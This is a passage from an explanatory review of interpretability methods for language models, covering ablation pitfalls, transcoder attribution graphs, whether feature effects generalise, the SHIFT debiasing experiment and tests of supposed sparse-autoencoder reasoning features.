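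Normalisation can partly compensate for an ablation even when there is no backup component. Suppose a later layer divides an activation of (3, 4) by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8), and the score for an answer is the sum of these numbers, 1.4. Ablating a feature that supplies the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which the layer turns into (0, 1). The score falls by 0.4, even though the feature had supplied 0.6 of it. If the researcher had kept the divisor at 5, the score would have fallen by 0.6.

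Two features can also be redundant from the start. If the output depends only on the larger of two features' activations and the two are equal, ablating either feature changes nothing, but ablating both removes the whole effect. Absorption can similarly make a concept's effect look too small when another feature carries the concept. A researcher should therefore try ablating related features together before concluding from a weak effect that the model does not use a concept. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in whole components, which is little evidence about how often single features have backups.

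### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The methods so far change features inside the original model. Another approach is to build a replacement model whose parts are easier to trace, then test the resulting explanations on the original. Ameisen et al. (2025) and Lindsey et al. (2025) did this with transcoders, which Arora et al. describe as networks that express an MLP block's nonlinear computation through a large set of sparse features.

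While an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output. If x is the input and y is the output, a simple transcoder computes

g = ReLU(Wx + c)

y ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + b

The encoder weights W, the directions dᵢ and the sparsity penalty have the same roles as in an SAE. A cross-layer transcoder, which Lindsey and colleagues use, lets a feature contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks as well.

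The features can then take the place of the hidden units in the model's MLP blocks. To match the original model on one particular text, the replacement also needs error terms. If researchers hold these errors, the attention weights and the sizes used in normalisation fixed, the path from one feature to the input of another becomes linear. The direct contribution of feature i to the value that feature j receives before its ReLU is

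gᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the row of encoder weights for feature j, after any fixed normalisation. For example, if a feature for Dallas has a strength of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the encoder weights of a feature for Texas, it contributes 3. An attribution graph shows the active features and the contributions between them, together with the input tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

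The graph describes the replacement model on that text, but the original model might compute the same output differently, so a perfect match on one text does not guarantee a correct prediction after an edit. Suppose an MLP block computes y = x². At x = 2, a transcoder feature ReLU(3x − 3) gives 3, and adding an error term of 1 gives the correct output of 4. If an edit raises x to 3, the transcoder with the same error term gives 7, while the original block gives 9.

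This is why Lindsey and colleagues also changed feature strengths in the original model. If a Texas feature supports "Austin" in the graph, reducing that feature should make "Austin" less likely in the original model too. A matching result supports the predicted effect because the original attention and MLP blocks can respond to the change. It is also better evidence than the same result in the replacement model, where the graph's assumptions are built in.

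But these tests do not confirm every part of a graph. Grant and colleagues note that some edits multiplied feature values by as much as 15, which could move activations far outside their natural distribution. Success at that strength is weak evidence about the feature's influence at its normal strength. A graph with fixed attention weights cannot explain why the model attended to a particular token, and a test of a few features can miss other routes to the same answer.

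Agreement between different methods can strengthen the case for the broader explanation. For example, Arora and colleagues edited hidden units and also found support for a two-step route from city to capital. But they used a different model, so their result does not validate the individual connections in the graph by Lindsey and colleagues. To test one of those connections, a researcher would have to change the first feature within its normal range in the original model and check whether the second changes by about the predicted amount.

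## Whether a feature's effect carries over to new inputs

Even a well-designed intervention on the original model gives direct evidence only about the prompts tested. The fifth premise of the argument for causal claims, that an effect measured on some inputs holds on others, needs separate evidence. That evidence is mixed so far. Ablating features related to gender made a classifier much more accurate on combinations of gender and profession absent from its training data. But many features that seemed to represent reasoning became active when researchers inserted a few words such as "wait" into ordinary text.

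### Average effects and changed distributions

The statement "ablating this feature makes refusal less likely" could be about the average effect over a set of prompts, the effect on every prompt in the set, or the effect on prompts of a different kind. Joshi and colleagues point out that a typical patching experiment supports only the claim about the average. A researcher can check the claim about every prompt by looking at the results one by one. The claim about other kinds of prompts requires an assumption about how those prompts differ from the tested ones.

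Researchers in causal inference call this the problem of transport. Ablating a feature may have different effects on two kinds of text, and a second set of prompts may contain those two kinds in different proportions from the first.

| Kind of text | Effect of ablation on a score | Share of first set | Share of second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | −2 | 80% | 20% |
| Long documents | +0.5 | 20% | 80% |
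| **Average effect** | | −1.5 | 0 |

The average effect disappears in the second set, although neither the model nor the feature has changed. A researcher who knew the effect on each kind of text could have predicted this:

average effect on new prompts = Σ (share of kind k among the new prompts × effect on kind k)

The formula works only if the first set includes every kind of text in the second, and if the effect on each kind is the same in both sets. A language model's weights are fixed, so the same edit to the same prompt always changes the output probabilities in the same way. An effect can therefore fail to carry over only because the prompts differ in some way that affects the later layers or the SAE's encoder. Researchers rarely know which differences matter. For example, sorting prompts by length would not be enough if the effect also depended on whether a question was polite.

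Joshi and colleagues argue that such unexamined assumptions explain why edits to a model's stored facts often fail to generalise. They leave open whether the theory of transport can predict which prompts an edit will work on before the edit is made.

In a comparison of the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each, about half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Commonly, a claim extended a result from one input distribution to others. The estimate of half is rough because the comparison treats verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and some researchers may use them more loosely.

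### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The best evidence that a feature's effect can carry over to new inputs comes from SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method Marks and colleagues built on their feature circuits. SHIFT is for classifiers that rely on a cue they should ignore, when the training data contains nothing to separate that cue from the intended one.

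Their test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using the biased training set.
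2. They found a circuit of 67 features with large estimated effects on the classifier's accuracy on that set.
3. They read texts on which each feature was most active, looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. One example was a feature that promotes female-associated words in biographies of women.
4. They set those 55 features to zero.
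5. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still ablated.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, in percent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
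|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablation removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Ablating randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

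This supports the fifth premise because the researchers chose and judged the features without seeing a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. They could not have determined from the biased data alone whether the classifier should use gender or profession. They used their interpretation of each feature to predict what removing it would do on the missing combinations, and they were largely right.

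The scores also show how selective the ablation was. Since the four groups are equally large, the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses is the profession score plus the gender score minus 50. Ablation lowered this average from 99.3% to 92.5% and raised the average for the other two groups from 24.5% to 84.5%. Some of the loss must come from weakening the gender cue, which gave the right answer for the first two groups, but the 55 features may also have carried some information about profession.

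Side effects were larger in Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers ablated 43 of the 46 features in the circuit. Profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and by the same calculation, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%. Retraining the classifier then raised accuracy to 95.0% overall and 92.9% for the worst group, so it could evidently recover the profession from what remained. But these later scores also reflect the retraining, so the score before retraining is the relevant one for a causal claim.

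### What the neuron baseline shows

Marks and colleagues first tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't choose which to ablate. To give the neuron method an advantage, they then used the labels in the balanced set to find the 55 neurons with the largest effects on gender accuracy. After they ablated these neurons by setting them to their average values, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group was still only 41.5%. In Gemma, ablating 43 neurons chosen in this way lowered accuracy on the worst group from 18.2% to 5.6%.

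The researchers' explanation is that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help detect profession. This fits the idea that neurons mix concepts, but the comparison doesn't fully establish it. In Pythia, the classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time after the 55 neurons were removed, so they held only part of the information about gender. If each neuron carries a small share of it, removing 55 neurons is a weaker edit than removing 55 features. A better comparison would ablate enough neurons to reduce the gender score to about 54% and then measure profession accuracy. The neurons were also chosen only for their effect on gender, so a different 55 might have done better.

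The neurons were again coordinates of the residual stream and of each block's output, not MLP hidden units. The result is good evidence that a person can sort and remove features more easily than these coordinates. But because the researchers ablated all 55 features together, the result doesn't show that any one feature has a reliable effect by itself.

### How much of the success comes from gendered words

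Gender is unusually easy to remove from these biographies because pronouns and titles reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests how much this matters. Ten of the 55 features came from an SAE on the model's input-token vectors, before any layer had processed them, so they could respond only to individual tokens. Ablating just these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the results for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

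The post also describes a method that doesn't use features, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and then train a classifier on layer 1 of the same model. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%, lower than SHIFT with retraining. Unlike SHIFT, deleting words also requires the researcher to know in advance that gender is the problem.

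The post seems right to conclude that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that the method is bad. The experiment shows that removing features for gendered words has a predictable effect on new biographies that use the same words, but not that the effect would carry over to a biography that reveals gender in some other way, such as by mentioning a women's college.

The post adds that later tests of similar methods have had promising results on more complex datasets, although the settings are still fairly artificial. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and found that SAEs also improved biased classifiers in Gemma-2-2B. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final score in the first 10% of training, which suggests that they learn the necessary features early. Scores with and without the language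 model's judgement correlated at 0.81, so its judgement made little difference to how the SAEs ranked. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Bias in Bios to compare its own way of choosing features with SHIFT, on models as large as Gemma-2-9B.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used a wider set of tasks and checked more directly for side effects. They found that ablating features in Gemma-2-9B could reduce demographic stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups, but the best way to choose features depended on the stereotype. Features chosen by attribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while features chosen by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

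An effect can also carry over to inputs where it should be absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares how much accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit with how much it loses when they ablate the circuits of five other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were no better than neuron circuits at limiting the effect to one task. The average difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. In three multiple-choice tasks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 55 to 72% of its original value, but ablating another task's circuit still lowered it by 26 to 31%.

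### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Reasoning is a harder test than gender because it has no fixed vocabulary. Several studies have looked for reasoning features by comparing feature activity on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features found this way respond to reasoning itself or to words that often accompany it.

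They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. The reasoning texts were difficult maths problems with written-out solutions and general questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from a large general corpus. For each combination, they selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

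For each feature, they then took the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few into an ordinary text, either at the beginning, scattered throughout, or in place of random words. In some versions, they also inserted the words that usually come before the token. The resulting text was not reasoning, so a feature for reasoning should have stayed inactive.

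The table pools the 14 combinations for two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It shows how much the inserted words raised a feature's activity, using whichever insertion method had the largest effect.

| Effect of inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of selected features | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | At least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
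| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted words activated 45 to 90% of the features, but this includes small effects. They also took the best result from several ways of inserting words, which makes a small effect more likely to appear by chance. The 44% with large effects are stronger evidence, although even a large effect doesn't mean that a feature became as active as it is on real reasoning. One could also object that reasoning is likely to follow "wait", so a feature that detects the start of reasoning might respond to the word.

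The second test addresses some of these problems. The researchers took up to 20 of the features that had passed the first test in each combination, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, guess what each one detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **Text without reasoning that activates the feature.** It counted if the feature reached at least half of its highest strength on the original reasoning texts. One example was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue".
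- **Reasoning that does not activate the feature.** Gemini rewrote a text that strongly activated the feature, keeping its meaning but changing its style. The new version counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of its highest strength.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. After the search, it classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on formal openings such as "We are given".

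These results are strong evidence against calling any of the features "the reasoning feature". Gemini searched specifically for failures, so the results don't show how often the features would be wrong on ordinary inputs. Running the same search on a feature for something simpler, such as Arabic script, would show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a search for single features would miss.

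Both tests concern only when a feature is active. The only test of effects on the output was a small steering experiment with three features in the larger Gemma 3 model, each set to twice its highest observed strength. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. On competition maths problems, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and did not change for the third. The researchers describe the effects as minimal or slightly harmful, but the largest drops are substantial. Such strong steering may simply have disrupted the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features contribute to reasoning at their usual strengths.

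### Why sparsity could favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue and miss the reasoning. They describe the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears in most reasoning texts. The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning. It varies randomly from text to text and spreads over k − 1 further directions, all perpendicular to one another and to v₁. Its average squared length is 1.

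Suppose an SAE already has all the right directions and chooses the strengths using the usual L1 penalty with weight λ. As in the triangle example, the penalty moves each strength λ/2 closer to zero, and any value smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue is one large number and mostly survives. The rest consists of many small numbers, most of which the penalty can eliminate. The theorem states that the average squared length of what survives is at most

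b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

For example, suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the penalty removes anything below 0.2. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. If the other part is spread over 100 directions, its value in each is typically about 0.1, and at most 5.4% of its squared length remains. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% remains. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses nearly all the rest, even though both were equally large in the activation.

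This explanation assumes that reasoning has no sparse structure. If a model reasoned by combining a few reusable steps, each with its own direction, only a few numbers would be large on any given text, and the penalty would not remove them. The theorem also assumes fixed directions, whereas a real SAE could learn new ones for common patterns. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, not as a description of how SAEs train.

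### Which effects carry over

The successful and unsuccessful cases may involve much the same kind of feature. The ten token-level features in the SHIFT experiment detect cue words, as many of the supposed reasoning features do. The cases differ in how closely the cue follows the concept on new inputs. Nearly all the biographies of women presumably contain "she" or "her", whether the person is a nurse or a professor, so removing features for such words removes most of the information about gender. But reasoning and the word "wait" can each occur without the other.

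The new inputs also differed from the old ones to varying degrees. SHIFT's test set used biographies from the same source as the training data, with new combinations of the same genders and professions. Gemini wrote texts specifically to separate each feature from reasoning. The agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues is an intermediate case, since it carried over from template sentences to Wikipedia but failed when the sentence ended in an adverb.

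Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on SAE features failed when the distribution of inputs changed. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to training data that did not determine which features should generalise, rather than to a fault of SAEs in general. In the biased biographies, for example, features for gender and for profession predict the label equally well, so training does not favour the profession features. The researchers who used SHIFT had to decide themselves which features the classifier should use.

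To test whether a claim about a feature will carry over, a researcher can therefore collect texts in which the concept appears without its usual cues, and texts in which the cues appear without the concept. For reasoning, the full set would be solutions with and without the usual phrases, and ordinary text with and without them. The researcher would then ablate the feature at its normal strength and report the effect on each of these four groups separately, as Marks and colleagues did with their worst-group accuracy. Ma and colleagues built texts of this kind but used them only to measure when features are active. A feature could be active on texts that lack the concept yet affect the answer only on texts that contain it, and only an intervention on all four groups would show this.
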